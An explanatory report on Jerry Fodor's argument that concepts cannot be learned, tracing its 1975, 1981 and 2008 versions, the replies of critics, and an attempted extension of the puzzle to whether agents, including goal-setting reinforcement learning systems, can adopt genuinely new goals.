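# Fodor's puzzle of concept learning and whether a goal can be new

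## What are a concept, a goal and a learner that tests hypotheses?

Fodor's puzzle of concept learning is a problem in the philosophy of mind about whether anyone can learn a concept that is new to them. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) thought that learning a concept means forming a hypothesis and testing it, and that nobody can form a hypothesis without already having the concepts in it. Goals seem to raise the same problem, because a person has to be able to represent a goal in order to pursue it, and it is not obvious how she could invent one that her earlier ideas did not contain.

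A girl alone in a bedroom with a ball, a bin and a rug decides to stand on the rug and throw the ball into the bin. She gets a point for every throw that lands and tries to reach ten. Nobody suggested the game, and nobody will reward her for winning. Games like hers are common. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to make up single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom and collected 98 of them. The three most common building blocks of these games combine into throwing a ball into a bin. In the free-play experiments of *Explore, Exploit, Create*, 140 adults and 19 children aged three to eight invented many different goals and put effort into pursuing them without outside reward.

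Before she thought of her game, the girl must have had some way of thinking about balls, bins and rugs, about throwing, about one thing being inside another, and about keeping count. It is harder to say whether she could already think of the game itself. In one sense she could, because she had the parts and could put them together, but the game had never crossed her mind until this afternoon. Most of the dispute over Fodor's puzzle is about whether it matters more that she could have thought of the game or that she hadn't.

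### Concepts and the language they belong to

Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a concept is. The main options in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) are mental representations, abilities (having the concept of a cat is being able to tell cats from other things and draw inferences about them) and abstract objects, roughly the meanings of words. Fodor held that concepts are mental representations, which is also the default view in cognitive science. On this view, a concept is an item in the mind that lets its owner think about a property. A person uses the concept DOG, written in capitals by convention, to think about being a dog. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), who argue against Fodor in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, quote his rough definition, which ties a concept to a sentence with a gap in it, such as "X is a dog", so a concept is smaller than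 a whole thought. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, likewise use the word only for representations smaller than a complete proposition, so DOG is a concept but THE DOG IS ASLEEP is not.

The content of a representation is what it is about. DOG has the property of being a dog as its content; THE DOG IS ASLEEP has a state of affairs. It helps to keep the representation and its content apart, because two representations can be about the same thing. George Orwell was Eric Blair, yet a reader may have plenty of beliefs about Orwell and none that she would express with the name "Blair". She then has room for two representations of one man. (Philosophers in the tradition of Gottlob Frege would add that the two names also differ in meaning, since each presents the man in its own way.)

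Fodor's 1975 book *The Language of Thought* revived a medieval idea about how such representations work together. According to the language of thought hypothesis, people think in an inner system of symbols, often called Mentalese, whose words combine into sentences. Mentalese has no sounds, but as in a spoken language, the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words and how they fit together. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, someone who knows that whales are mammals and that Moby Dick is a whale concludes that Moby Dick is a mammal by passing from two inner sentences to a third. Part of the hypothesis's appeal is that a small vocabulary can express many thoughts. Anyone who can think that the ball is in the bin and who also has the concept RUG can think that the ball is on the rug, or that it is in the bin and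 not on the rug, without learning each thought separately.

Some concepts in such a system are primitive, meaning they have no other concepts of the same mind as parts. The rest are complex. NOCTURNAL ANIMALS THAT LIVE IN TREES is plainly complex, but it is disputed whether concepts expressed by a single word have parts. The standard example of one that does is BACHELOR, which on the classical theory has the parts UNMARRIED and MAN, but there are few convincing cases like it. Philosophers long took KNOWLEDGE to consist of JUSTIFIED, TRUE and BELIEF, until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963, and they have not agreed on a definition since. Fodor concluded that most single-word concepts have no parts, a position called conceptual atomism. This report uses "primitive" only for concepts without parts, although computer scientists sometimes use it for any term that has its own name,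 even one that abbreviates a long combination a program built earlier.

Expressive power is the range of everything that a system's primitives can represent in combination, whether or not anyone ever combines them. Rule and Piantadosi give an example from a model of how children learn words. Its learner starts with CAUSE, GO and UP, among others, and can build

LIFT(x, y) = CAUSE(x, GO(y, UP)),

which means that x lifts y when x causes y to go up. A child with those parts has LIFT within her expressive power even if she has never given lifting a thought. Without UP, or something else that does its work, no rearrangement of the remaining parts would produce it.

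### A learner that tests hypotheses

Psychologists have studied concept learning in the laboratory since the 1950s using the same basic task. A participant sees simple objects that differ in shape, colour or size, is told which ones a made-up word applies to, and has to work out the rule. Suppose a "dax" is anything small or red. The learner has the concepts SMALL and RED and the operators AND, OR and NOT.

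We can list everything this learner could take "dax" to mean. Using only SMALL and RED, it can distinguish four kinds of block: small and red, small but not red, large and red, and large but not red. (LARGE here means NOT SMALL.) A rule classifies each kind as a dax or not a dax, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. Each rule can be written in infinitely many ways, since NOT NOT RED is equivalent to RED, but every formula expresses one of the same sixteen rules. They include SMALL, RED, SMALL AND RED, SMALL OR RED, and the two useless rules on which every block is a dax or none is. These sixteen rules are the learner's hypothesis space, the set of candidate answers it can choose from.

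Now the experimenter shows four blocks and labels each one truthfully. If the learner starts out equally confident in every candidate, the lesson goes as follows.

| Block shown | Label | Candidates left | Confidence in SMALL OR RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | none | 16 | 1/16 |
| small and blue | dax | 8 | 1/8 |
| large and red | dax | 4 | 1/4 |
| large and blue | not a dax | 2 | 1/2 |
| small and red | dax | 1 | 1 |

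The first block rules out the half of the candidates under which small blue things are not daxes, and each later block halves what is left. After the third block, the two remaining candidates are SMALL OR RED and the rule that a dax is small or red but not both. The fourth block rules out one of them.

Most current models describe the same process with probabilities. The learner gives each hypothesis h a starting probability P(h), called the prior, and on seeing data d revises it by Bayes' rule:

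P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d).

Here P(d | h) is how likely the data would be if h were true. P(d) is the total probability of the data, which is the same for every hypothesis, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. The prior usually favours short formulas. "Small or red but not both" takes eight symbols to write with AND, OR and NOT, while SMALL OR RED takes three. A learner that initially found the shorter rule four times as likely as the longer one would be 80% confident in it after the third block, before seeing a small red block. If labels can be wrong, a mismatch makes a rule less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose the learner knows that one label in twenty is wrong and starts with equal confidence in all sixteen rules. After four blocks, it would be about 81% confident in SMALL OR RED, with the rest of its confidence spread over the other fifteen.

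In each version, only the learner's confidence changes. A candidate's probability may fall to zero, but no new candidate can be added, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability, and a prior of zero stays zero. For example, suppose a dax is anything round, and the learner has no concept ROUND and no way to build it. The experimenter shows a small red ball and calls it a dax, then shows a small red cube and says it is not one. The learner sees both objects as the same kind, and none of its sixteen rules separates them, so more examples will not help. If the learner allows for some labels being wrong, it will keep shifting confidence among sixteen mistaken rules.

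Rule and Piantadosi likewise say that, in these models, the data can change the scores but not the set of hypotheses that receive them. They caution that many computer models never write out the whole space, and instead generate a few candidates at a time by sampling. So calling SMALL OR RED one of the learner's hypotheses from the start means that the learner could construct that rule, whether or not it had the rule in mind. The learner certainly gains a link between a word and a rule, and the belief that the rule is right, but Fodor denied that it gains a concept.

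### Two definitions of a goal

Philosophers group goals with beliefs, desires and intentions, which Bertrand Russell called propositional attitudes. Each has a content and an attitude towards that content. Mary walks to the refrigerator because she believes there is orange juice in it and wants to drink some. She could also have feared or hoped that there was orange juice in it, and the content would have been the same. In Fodor's version, a sentence of Mentalese takes the place of the content, and philosophers speak loosely of a "belief box" and a "desire box" for the different roles a sentence can play in the mind. When the girl's ball drops into the bin, THE BALL IS IN THE BIN goes into her belief box. A moment earlier, the same sentence was in her box for things to bring about. On this account, a goal is a content plus an attitude of pursuit.

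Psychologists have a similar definition. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) quotes Andrew Elliot and James Fryer, who define a goal as a mental representation of a future object that an organism is committed to approach or avoid. This excludes behavior that a system produces reliably without representing it. For example, the philosopher Daniel Dennett reported a programmer's complaint that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". It reliably did, but nothing in its code represented doing so. Fodor replied that a rule may be implicit in how a system runs without the system ever consulting it. By Elliot and Fryer's definition, the program has a habit of getting its queen out early but no goal of doing so. Habits can presumably change without any new representation, so the question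 about inventing goals does not arise for them in the same form.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, has a more mechanical definition. For Colas and colleagues a goal is a pair, g = (z, R). The first member, z, is a compact code for the goal, called a goal embedding. The second, R, is a goal-achievement function, which takes the state of the world and returns a score for progress towards the goal. For a robot that has to put a ball in a bin, z might be the coordinates of the bin, and R could be

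R(s) = 1 if the distance between the ball's position in state s and z is less than ε, and 0 otherwise,

where ε is a small tolerance. The robot's policy, the function that selects its next action, takes z as an input along with the current state, and training adjusts it to earn more of the reward that R gives out. The policy does roughly the job that commitment does in the psychologists' definition.

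This formula doesn't quite cover the girl's game. She has to stay on the rug and keep score over many throws, so no single snapshot of the room shows whether she has won. Davidson and colleagues handle such cases by writing each game as a short program that scores a whole sequence of actions. A usable definition has to cover both kinds of case. A goal is therefore an outcome or activity that an agent represents and is set to bring about, together with some way of telling whether it has done so.

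The philosophical and technical definitions differ on where a goal's content is located. A Mentalese sentence gets its meaning from its parts, so removing BIN from THE BALL IS IN THE BIN changes the goal. A goal embedding can contain much less information. In some of the systems that Colas and colleagues review, it is only an index that marks, say, the third objective on a list of ten, without describing that objective. The goal-achievement function alone then determines what counts as success. So working out what a machine must already be able to represent before it can adopt a goal requires examining its goal-achievement function as well as its goal embedding.

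### Agents that choose their own goals

In most reinforcement learning, engineers supply the goals. An autotelic agent, from the Greek words for "self" and "end", generates its own goals and learning signals. Colas and colleagues apply the term to any agent that selects its goals, even when engineers have fixed in advance how it represents them, which ones are allowed and how it scores them. In more ambitious designs, the agent learns some or all of these itself.

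An agent's goal space is the set of goals that its goal generator can produce. If a program explores a maze by choosing a spot and trying to reach it, its goal space is all the reachable positions. It may choose a different target every time, and may come to prefer targets it is getting better at reaching, but it will never set itself the goal of visiting every corner in a particular order, because no single position represents that goal. Goal spaces can also be combinatorial. In a 2021 system, Adam Stooke and colleagues defined goals as logical formulas over relations such as being near, on, seeing and holding, with their negations, applied to objects, players and floors. The dax task also builds formulas from a few predicates and logical operators, but the dax learner looks for the formula that fits the labels, while the agent tries to make a formula true.

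In both examples the designers fixed the space of goals, and practice changes only how often the agent attempts each goal and how well it does. Similarly, the labelled blocks changed only the learner's confidence in its sixteen rules. If the girl's goal space is everything she can build from her concepts, such as BALL, BIN, RUG and THROW, then it contained her game before she thought of it, in the same sense that the sixteen rules included SMALL OR RED before the experimenter labelled the first block.

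## Why did Fodor hold that concepts cannot be learned?

Fodor argued for more than thirty years that the dax learner gains no concept when it settles on SMALL OR RED, but his argument kept changing. In 1975 he claimed that learning cannot increase the expressive power of a mind. In 1981 he claimed that people do not learn most of the concepts they have single words for, and by 2008 he thought that nobody learns any concept. Rule and Piantadosi distinguish these three versions and find that one of the few claims they share is that hypothesis testing cannot supply a primitive concept.

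### Meno's question

A related puzzle appears in Plato's *Meno*. Socrates says that he does not know what virtue is and proposes to find out. Meno asks how he can look for something when he has no idea what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma: someone who knows the answer has no need to inquire, and someone who doesn't know it cannot, because he does not know what to look for. He replies that the soul learned everything before birth, and that what people call learning is recollection. To support this, he questions an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry. After two wrong guesses, the boy agrees to a correct way of drawing a square with twice the area of a given one.

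Meno's puzzle is about knowledge, while Fodor's is about being able to have a thought at all. The boy in the *Meno* understood Socrates' question but did not know the answer, whereas a learner who lacks the concept ROUND cannot even consider the right answer. Both solutions say that the learner already had what he seemed to acquire. Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, notes that on some readings of Plato a person can learn what she already had. Deigan thinks that applying this to concepts would change the wording of Fodor's conclusion but not its substance.

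Fodor did not claim to have discovered the problem. In *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005), the Cognitive Science Society's transcript of a symposium, he restated his argument and said that empiricists since John Locke, apart from the behaviorists, had more or less explicitly accepted the point about primitive concepts. He described David Hume as thinking that people learn complex concepts and that primitive ones are obviously innate. The empiricists could accept this calmly because they thought that the primitives were few and came from the senses.

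### 1975: learning cannot increase expressive power

In *The Language of Thought*, Fodor mainly wanted to show that psychology needs inner representations and cannot be reduced to behaviorism or neuroscience. He then had to explain what learning would be for a mind that thinks in Mentalese. He distinguished learning a concept from other ways of acquiring it. If a surgeon implanted COW in someone's brain, or a blow to the head produced it, that person would have acquired the concept without learning it. To learn COW from cows, they would have to treat their experiences of cows as evidence about what COW applies to. Fodor thought that only hypothesis testing gave experience this role, and wrote in 1975 that no other kind of theory of concept learning seemed conceivable.

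The argument then runs as follows.

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what it applies to and test them against evidence.
2. A learner can form only hypotheses that its existing concepts can express.
3. If the target concept is a combination of existing concepts, the mind could already express it, and its expressive power stays the same.
4. If the target concept is a primitive that the existing concepts cannot express, the learner cannot form the correct hypothesis, and so cannot learn it.
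5. Therefore, learning never increases a mind's expressive power.

Fodor applied this to learning languages too. A child who learns the English word "round" has to work out that it applies to round things, so she needs some way of representing round things. Amini (2023), in *Fodor on Concepts and Language*, states the general claim that nobody can learn a language whose predicates have extensions (the sets of things they apply to) that her earlier system of representation could not express. Rule and Piantadosi compare this to programming. A Python programmer can define as many new functions as she likes, but none of them will let Python express something it could not express before.

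This conclusion is less extreme than Fodor's reputation suggests. It is consistent with a mind that has only a few dozen innate primitives but, with good rules for combining them, could build thousands of concepts that had never occurred to it. Fodor did not clearly say whether building them would count as learning. He described a process "in which novel complex concepts are composed" out of given elements, but put "concept learning" in quotation marks, as he often did when he thought a learner was only changing its beliefs about concepts it already had.

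In the same year, Fodor brought his argument to a debate between Noam Chomsky and the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. Piaget thought that children pass through stages, each with richer thinking than the last. In his best-known demonstration, a young child watches someone pour water from a wide glass into a narrow one and says there is now more water, because the level is higher. A few years later, the same child says the amount is unchanged. Suppose the older child has a concept of quantity that the younger child could not express. Then the younger child cannot have acquired it by testing hypotheses, because she could not have framed the right one. If she could have framed it, confirming it did not make her conceptual system richer.

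*Nativism, Rationalism and Empiricism* (2014), a post on the linguistics blog Faculty of Language, summarises this as a charge of incoherence against anyone who treats such changes as learning. How well the charge applies to Piaget depends on what he meant by learning. According to the linguist and cognitive scientist Piattelli-Palmarini, in *Fodor and the Innateness of All (Basic) Concepts* (2017), Piaget thought that children generate hypotheses by organising what they take in from their surroundings, and revise the hypotheses that prove inconsistent. On that account, Fodor can fairly ask where the concepts in the hypotheses come from. Fodor accepted that a child might gain concepts as she develops, for example as her working memory grows, but he denied that this would be learning.

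### 1981: most single-word concepts are primitive

Fodor's 1975 argument does not establish how many primitive concepts people have. In a 1981 paper, he argued that they have an enormous number. Laurence and Margolis (2002), in *Radical Concept Nativism*, set out the argument in seven steps, which reduce to five.

1. Surgery and other such oddities aside, every concept is either learned or innate.
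2. People learn concepts only by testing hypotheses.
3. Hypothesis testing can produce a new concept only if the concept is complex, because the learner can then assemble it from parts.
4. Nearly all concepts that have a word to themselves are primitive.
5. Therefore, nearly all such concepts are unlearned, and so innate.

The third premise is a concession to ordinary theories of learning. Fodor suggested that a mind might at first hold a complex concept only as a hypothesis, unavailable to reasoning, memory and perception. If evidence then supported the hypothesis and made the concept available for general thought, that would count as learning. On this view the dax learner does learn SMALL OR RED, provided it could not already use that concept for other purposes.

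Empiricists could accept the first three premises and reject the fourth. They thought that concepts such as TRIANGLE, XYLOPHONE and GRANDMOTHER were complex and ultimately built from sensory ones, so Fodor had to show that such concepts cannot be broken down. He argued for this mainly by pointing to a long record of failed definitions. His own example was the verb "paint", which he could not define even with the help of the noun. Painting a thing is not simply covering it with paint, since an explosion in a paint factory can cover bystanders without painting them. Requiring that a person do the covering is not enough, because someone who kicks over a bucket and covers her shoes has not painted them. Requiring that the person do it intentionally is not enough either, because Michelangelo intentionally covered the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint, yet Fodor said that he was painting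 a picture on the ceiling and not painting the ceiling. The definition still fails if covering the surface must be the painter's main intention, because when Michelangelo dips his brush, his main intention at that moment is to cover the tip with paint, and he is not painting his brush.

Laurence and Margolis have some doubts about this example. It sounds odd to say that Michelangelo painted his brush, but that may be because people normally have no reason to say it, not because it is false. One verb also proves little about tens of thousands of words. But Fodor's opponents have produced few successful definitions.

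Fodor also did not think that prototypes could replace definitions. A prototype lists the features that members of a category usually, but not always, have. He objected that prototypes don't combine as concepts do. A typical pet is a dog or a cat and a typical fish is something like a trout, but a typical pet fish is a goldfish. The concept GRANDMOTHERS MOST OF WHOSE GRANDCHILDREN ARE MARRIED TO DENTISTS has no prototype, though anyone who has the concepts that make it up can understand it.

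If both routes fail, the stock of innate concepts is vast. Laurence and Margolis estimate that an adult knows at least 60,000 words, so each person would have at least 60,000 innate concepts. The total would have to be much larger, because any normal infant could have grown up speaking any language, and because people keep inventing things that need new words. Even MODEM and CARBURETOR would be innate. Fodor seems to have been uneasy about this. He told his readers that he didn't expect to convince them, and added, "I am not convinced myself."

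Some critics reply that hypothesis testing is a poor description of how concepts form. Hume, for example, thought that people come to think of winged horses because the imagination takes ideas apart and recombines them. This does not require confirming a hypothesis about winged horses. Laurence and Margolis agree, but point out that Fodor can drop hypothesis testing from the 1981 argument without much loss. He can say that every concept is either constructed from primitives or innate. If single-word concepts have no parts, they are not constructed, so they are innate.

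The psychologist Jean Mandler argued both points at the 2005 Cognitive Science Society symposium. She thought it implausible that newborns test hypotheses, since they have no concepts in which to state them. She proposed that infants attend to how things move and redescribe what they see in a small innate vocabulary of about sixteen spatial notions, such as UP, CONTAINER and CONTACT. An infant's first concept of ANIMAL would then be something that starts moving by itself, moves rhythmically and responds to other things from a distance. If she is right, at least some early concepts have parts, and Fodor's fourth premise is less secure than he thought. But infants would still build every concept from an innate vocabulary, so her proposal does not challenge his 1975 conclusion.

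### 2008: even complex concepts cannot be learned

By the 2005 symposium, Fodor thought he had conceded too much. His critics had spent decades disputing whether most concepts are primitive, and he had decided he didn't need that premise. He gave a shorter argument, which he repeated in *LOT 2*, his 2008 sequel to *The Language of Thought*.

1. To learn a concept C is to form and confirm a hypothesis about it.
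2. Anyone who can think about something as a C has the concept C.
3. To form the hypothesis that C expresses the property of being C, a learner has to think about that property.
4. Therefore, a learner who can form the hypothesis already has C, and cannot learn it.

Fodor's example was BACHELOR, a concept that does have a definition. To learn it by testing hypotheses, someone has to confirm that BACHELOR expresses the property of being an unmarried man, and to confirm that, she has to think about that property. But if she can think about it, Fodor said, she already has the concept BACHELOR. She may not know the English word "bachelor", but she can learn it. In the 1981 version of the argument, BACHELOR would have been one of the few single-word concepts that people could learn, since it has parts.

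Fodor's 2008 book uses the example GREEN OR TRIANGULAR, which is much like SMALL OR RED. A learner has to consider whether the C things are the ones that are green or triangular, and according to Fodor she cannot do this without bringing the property of being green or triangular to mind. So she has the concept before she evaluates any evidence. Fodor now called his 1975 conclusion "too weak". He described the notion of concept learning as confused and claimed to know this a priori, meaning that no experiment could show otherwise. According to *No more Mad-dog Concept Nativism* (Japola-DesVergnes, 2013), he had already written down the essential step in 1975, when he observed that a concept that meets the conditions for being some concept Φ is Φ.

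This argument depends heavily on its second premise. In 1981, Fodor allowed that a complex concept could appear in a hypothesis before it was available to the rest of the mind, and he counted it as genuinely acquired once the rest of the mind could use it. In 2008, he counted being able to think the hypothesis as having the concept. Rule and Piantadosi complain that he never explained what "thinking of something" is, beyond calling it bringing something before the mind. Without an explanation, it is hard to say whether a mind has a concept just because the concept has appeared once in a hypothesis. A later section discusses the related distinction between the concepts a mind possesses and those it can use now.

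The argument also doesn't explain where the hypothesis came from. As Deigan describes Fodor's view, candidate hypotheses come from somewhere, but their origin is not a matter for logic. Suppose a woman combines UNMARRIED with MAN for the first time while trying to work out what "bachelor" means. Fodor's argument shows that she had the combination before she confirmed it was the right one. But she didn't have it in mind an hour earlier. The argument rules out confirming a hypothesis as what changed in between, but doesn't explain what did change.

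Fodor thought the argument was obviously sound, and at the symposium he offered an explanation of why so few people had noticed. He said that most English-speaking psychologists and philosophers of the past century had been pragmatists about concepts, meaning that they identified having a concept with having a skill, usually at sorting. He cited the psychologist Paul Bloom, who in his book on word learning treats the ability to discriminate as the test of whether a child has a concept. On this view, a dax learner who begins by sorting blocks at random and ends by sorting them correctly has plainly gained a concept.

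Fodor replied that this is backwards, because people sort things by thinking about which ones are Cs. Sorting is therefore one sign among many that someone has the concept. People can also think about things they cannot sort. A shopkeeper may worry about forged banknotes even though she cannot tell them from real ones. Fodor added that nobody can sort things that she cannot think about. This is too strong as stated, since a coin-counting machine sorts coins without thinking about them, but he presumably meant sorting that involves judging what each thing is.

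The banknote case is good evidence that having a concept is different from being able to sort things, but it does not settle whether the woman in the "bachelor" example had her concept all along. A philosopher can reject the pragmatist view and still say that having a concept takes more than its occurring briefly in a single hypothesis. For instance, the person might also have to be able to use the concept again when needed.

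### Triggering, doorknobs and locking

At the end of his talk, Fodor warned that his conclusion does not imply that concepts are innate. A mind can acquire a concept without learning it, and biologists know of several processes that might serve as models. One is imprinting, in which a newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees without weighing evidence that the thing is its mother. Fodor also mentioned parameter setting, Chomsky's proposal that a little exposure to a language selects among innate grammatical options, such as whether verbs come before or after their objects. He added that even Descartes knew a child must be exposed to English to speak it.

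Fodor usually called this kind of acquisition triggering. An experience triggers a concept when it makes the concept available without serving as evidence about what the concept applies to. He called the process brute-causal. Someone might acquire RED, without any reasoning, by opening her eyes in front of something red. A triggered concept can still be innate because, as Cain points out in *50,000 Innate Concepts*, an innate concept need not be ready for use at birth. The changes of puberty are innate in the same sense, although they arrive years later.

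In 1981 Fodor held that concepts are innate but latent until the right experience triggers them. In a 1998 book he still wrote that "you can only trigger a concept that's there", latent in the genes. Japola-DesVergnes finds no argument for this in his work. An infant might be born with a mechanism that produces RED when light of a certain kind reaches the eye, without being born with RED. Fodor came close to saying so in the same book, where he wrote that only the sensorium, the apparatus of the senses, has to be innate for RED, and that the sensorium is not a concept.

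Triggering creates its own problem, because if an experience does not have to be evidence for the concept it triggers, any experience might trigger any concept. Rule and Piantadosi imagine someone who acquires SATURN the first time she sees a swan. But people normally get DOORKNOB from doorknobs, and Stainton and Viger (2000), in *Review of Concepts*, ask on Fodor's behalf why they don't get it from kosher dill pickles. Fodor called this the doorknob/DOORKNOB problem. He thought hypothesis testing would have solved it, since doorknobs are the best evidence about doorknobs, but he had already ruled that out.

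Other philosophers gave up triggering because of this problem. Sterelny, in *Fodor's nativism*, agrees with Fodor that people do not usually acquire concepts by confirming definitions, but argues that the experiences that lead to concepts are not arbitrary and that the mind processes them, so most concepts cannot be triggered. Antony (2020), in *Not rational, but not brutely causal either*, adds a third category of "intelligible-causal" processes to Fodor's two. Japola-DesVergnes doubts that hypothesis testing does any better, because it does not explain why looking at a doorknob prompts hypotheses about doorknobs rather than cats.

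In *LOT 2*, Fodor tried to explain the connection with a two-stage process. The explanation starts from his theory of content, on which DOG is about dogs roughly because dogs reliably cause people to use it. A mind related to a property in this way has "locked" onto it. In the first stage, someone sees several doorknobs and forms a stereotype of them as small, roundish, fixed to a door and easy to turn. Fodor agreed that she learns the stereotype by ordinary induction. But a stereotype is not a concept, for the reasons the pet fish illustrates. In the second stage, her brain moves from the stereotype to a concept locked onto the property of being a doorknob. Fodor regarded this stage as neurology, "a kind of thing that our sort of brain tissue just does".

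He suggested that the second stage might depend on attractors, which are states that a system settles into from nearby starting points. That would explain why experience with pickles doesn't give people the concept DOORKNOB, because it produces a stereotype of pickles, which lies near a different attractor. The proposal would also give experience a real part in the origin of concepts. Fodor wanted to avoid what he called conceptual preformationism, the view that people grow concepts the way they grow fingers.

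Fodor denied that someone who learns a stereotype that reliably leads to a concept has thereby learned the concept, though it seems natural to say that she has. In a passage that Margolis and Laurence quote in *Learning Matters* (2011), he argues that learning one thing may be enough to acquire another without learning it. He said the ancient Greeks thought that stars were holes in the fabric of the heavens, and that this theory, though false, put them in a position to think about stars. Margolis and Laurence answer that a few odd cases do not show that no one ever learns a concept in this way. Their reply seems right as far as it goes, since Fodor claimed that concept learning is impossible, not just that it sometimes fails.

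Fodor also said little about how the brain would do its part in locking, and a reviewer of *LOT 2* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* called the locking proposal "an obscure mysticism". The proposal may not even have freed him from nativism, because he thought that the initial shape of the attractor landscape must be innate, although maturation or learning might change it later. If everyone is born with a valley for doorknobs in that landscape, they are born with something close to the concept DOORKNOB.

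### Acceptance and dismissal

A few people have accepted Fodor's conclusion or come close to it. Chomsky was sympathetic because children learn words so quickly, sometimes after hearing them once in confusing circumstances, yet end up with much the same meanings as each other. He inferred that they must be learning labels for concepts they already have. Piattelli-Palmarini also argues from the speed of word learning that we should accept Fodor's conclusion. The speed is good evidence that children bring a great deal to the task, but it does not show that they already have the concepts, since a mechanism that made new concepts quickly would produce the same pattern.

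*Fodor on Concepts* (2013), another post on Faculty of Language, defends the argument in two parts. The first is that induction requires a space of hypotheses, which the author considers beyond dispute. The second is that most words express concepts without parts, and the author invites anyone who dislikes the conclusion to refute this by producing definitions. One reader commented that the first part may be true only because it claims so little. If calling CARBURETOR innate just means that human brains can represent carburetors and cat brains cannot, hardly anyone would object.

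Many more philosophers have found the conclusion absurd. In the best-known objection, Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that for people to have innate concepts of carburetors, bureaucrats and quantum potentials, evolution would have had to anticipate all the physical and cultural environments of the future, and "obviously it didn't and couldn't do this". He estimated that our brains finished evolving about 30,000 years ago. A reader of *Fodor on Concepts* raised a similar worry about plants. People who live off the land distinguish the local species finely wherever they live, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if an innate list that evolved in one part of Africa matched the plants of Australia.

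Putnam's objection is strong against Fodor's 1981 claim that each of these concepts is separately innate. It has little force against the 1975 version, because evolution could have supplied a modest set of primitives from which people later built CARBURETOR. It does not apply to the 2008 version, which does not include the claim that any concept is innate. Even against the 1981 claim, the objection assumes that evolution can provide only what it has selected for. The immune system is a possible counterexample, since it can respond to molecules that none of our ancestors met. The same reader mentions that Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini used it as an analogy, but he found the comparison weak because the immune system is far less precise than a person learning to tell two grasses apart.

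Patricia Churchland found it "difficult to take such an idea seriously" and concluded instead that the language of thought hypothesis must be false, since it leads to this result. But the hypothesis may not be the source of the problem. Laurence and Margolis note that it has had many empiricist versions, whose supporters did not believe that the concept of a carburetor is innate. They also state Fodor's argument without mentioning a language of thought, so giving up the hypothesis does not automatically solve the problem.

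Putnam and Churchland may be right that Fodor's conclusion is false. If so, at least one of his premises is also false, but the absurdity of the conclusion does not show which. Laurence and Margolis compare the case to Zeno's paradoxes, which seem to prove that nobody can cross a room. People obviously can, and the paradoxes are worth studying because it is hard to say where the reasoning fails. Laurence and Margolis agree that Darwin would win in a choice between Darwin and Fodor. However, choosing Darwin would not explain how anybody gets a concept. Cowie also rejects Fodor's nativism, but warns in *Mad Dog Nativism* (1998) that its faults are not obvious enough to take for granted.

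Cain (2013), in *Learning, Concept Acquisition and Psychological Essentialism*, sorts the critics who engage with the argument by the premise they reject. Steven Pinker denies that most single-word concepts are primitive. If he is right, CARBURETOR need not be innate, but learning still only combines innate concepts. His objection therefore leaves intact Fodor's 1975 conclusion that learning cannot extend what a mind can represent. Critics who reject that conclusion have to challenge a different premise. They can try to show that people learn concepts by some process other than testing hypotheses, as Mandler does, or that a learner can frame a hypothesis about a property before she has a primitive concept of it.

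## What follows if the argument is applied to goals?

Fodor wrote about concepts, but every goal has a content too, and that content needs a source. If nobody can learn a concept she could not already think, then perhaps nobody can set herself a goal whose content she could not already think. No published work seems to apply Fodor's argument to goals, so the version below is this report's reconstruction.

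### From concepts to goals

1. To adopt a goal, an agent has to represent it.
2. To represent a goal, the agent needs the concepts that make up its content.
3. An agent cannot learn a concept that its existing concepts cannot express.
4. Therefore, learning never leads an agent to adopt a goal whose content goes beyond what it could already represent.

The first premise comes from the psychologists' definition of a goal as a kind of mental representation. One objection is that many systems work towards outcomes they do not represent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, as Colas and colleagues point out, the agent receives rewards but has no access to the function that computes them. Engineers could reward a robot for picking up round things, and it might become good at this without representing roundness. By the psychologists' definition, only the engineers would have a goal, and the robot's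 behaviour would be a habit. The first premise is therefore true almost by definition, but the argument does not apply to anything an agent does without representing the outcome it is working towards.

The closest published argument is from the philosopher Ian Hacking, as described by Allen (2018) in *Kinds behaving badly*. Hacking followed Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people act intentionally only under a description. Someone at a keyboard may intend to write a philosophy paper without intending to make a tapping noise or polish the keys, though she does both. Hacking added that when people invent new ways of classifying one another, they create new descriptions, and therefore new things that someone can intend to do. Before anyone used the classification "senior citizen", a man could pretend to be old, but he could not set out to pass as a senior citizen.

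Rachel Cooper objected that people can act intentionally without language. She imagined a man called Ug, who sits in a cave before human language developed and bangs flints together. He may be making music, sharpening the flints or trying to start a fire, and there is a fact about which of these he intends, though he has no words for it. Allen accepts this but replies that Ug still has to classify outcomes. If he wants music and sets fire to the bearskin he is sitting on, he must be able to recognise that this is not what he wanted. If he could not tell the two outcomes apart, he would be banging flints without intending either. This reply supports the second premise and shows that it requires concepts but not words, so it can apply to infants and animals.

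Hacking and Fodor would draw opposite conclusions from this. Hacking assumed that people invent classifications, and concluded that doing so expands the range of actions open to them. Fodor would have asked where the classifications came from. If people made SENIOR CITIZEN by combining PERSON, OLDER THAN and some number, then in the sense of his 1975 argument they could express it before they combined them.

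The second premise is compatible with the view that goals can come before concepts. *States as goal-directed concepts* (2023) proposes that agents form concepts in order to achieve goals. On this account, people who want to be warm come to group together things that are good for warming up, and so acquire the concept FIRE. Someone can want to be warm before she has FIRE, but she cannot want to light a fire until she has it. The proposal shows how a goal made of old concepts could lead to a new concept, which could then be part of a new goal.

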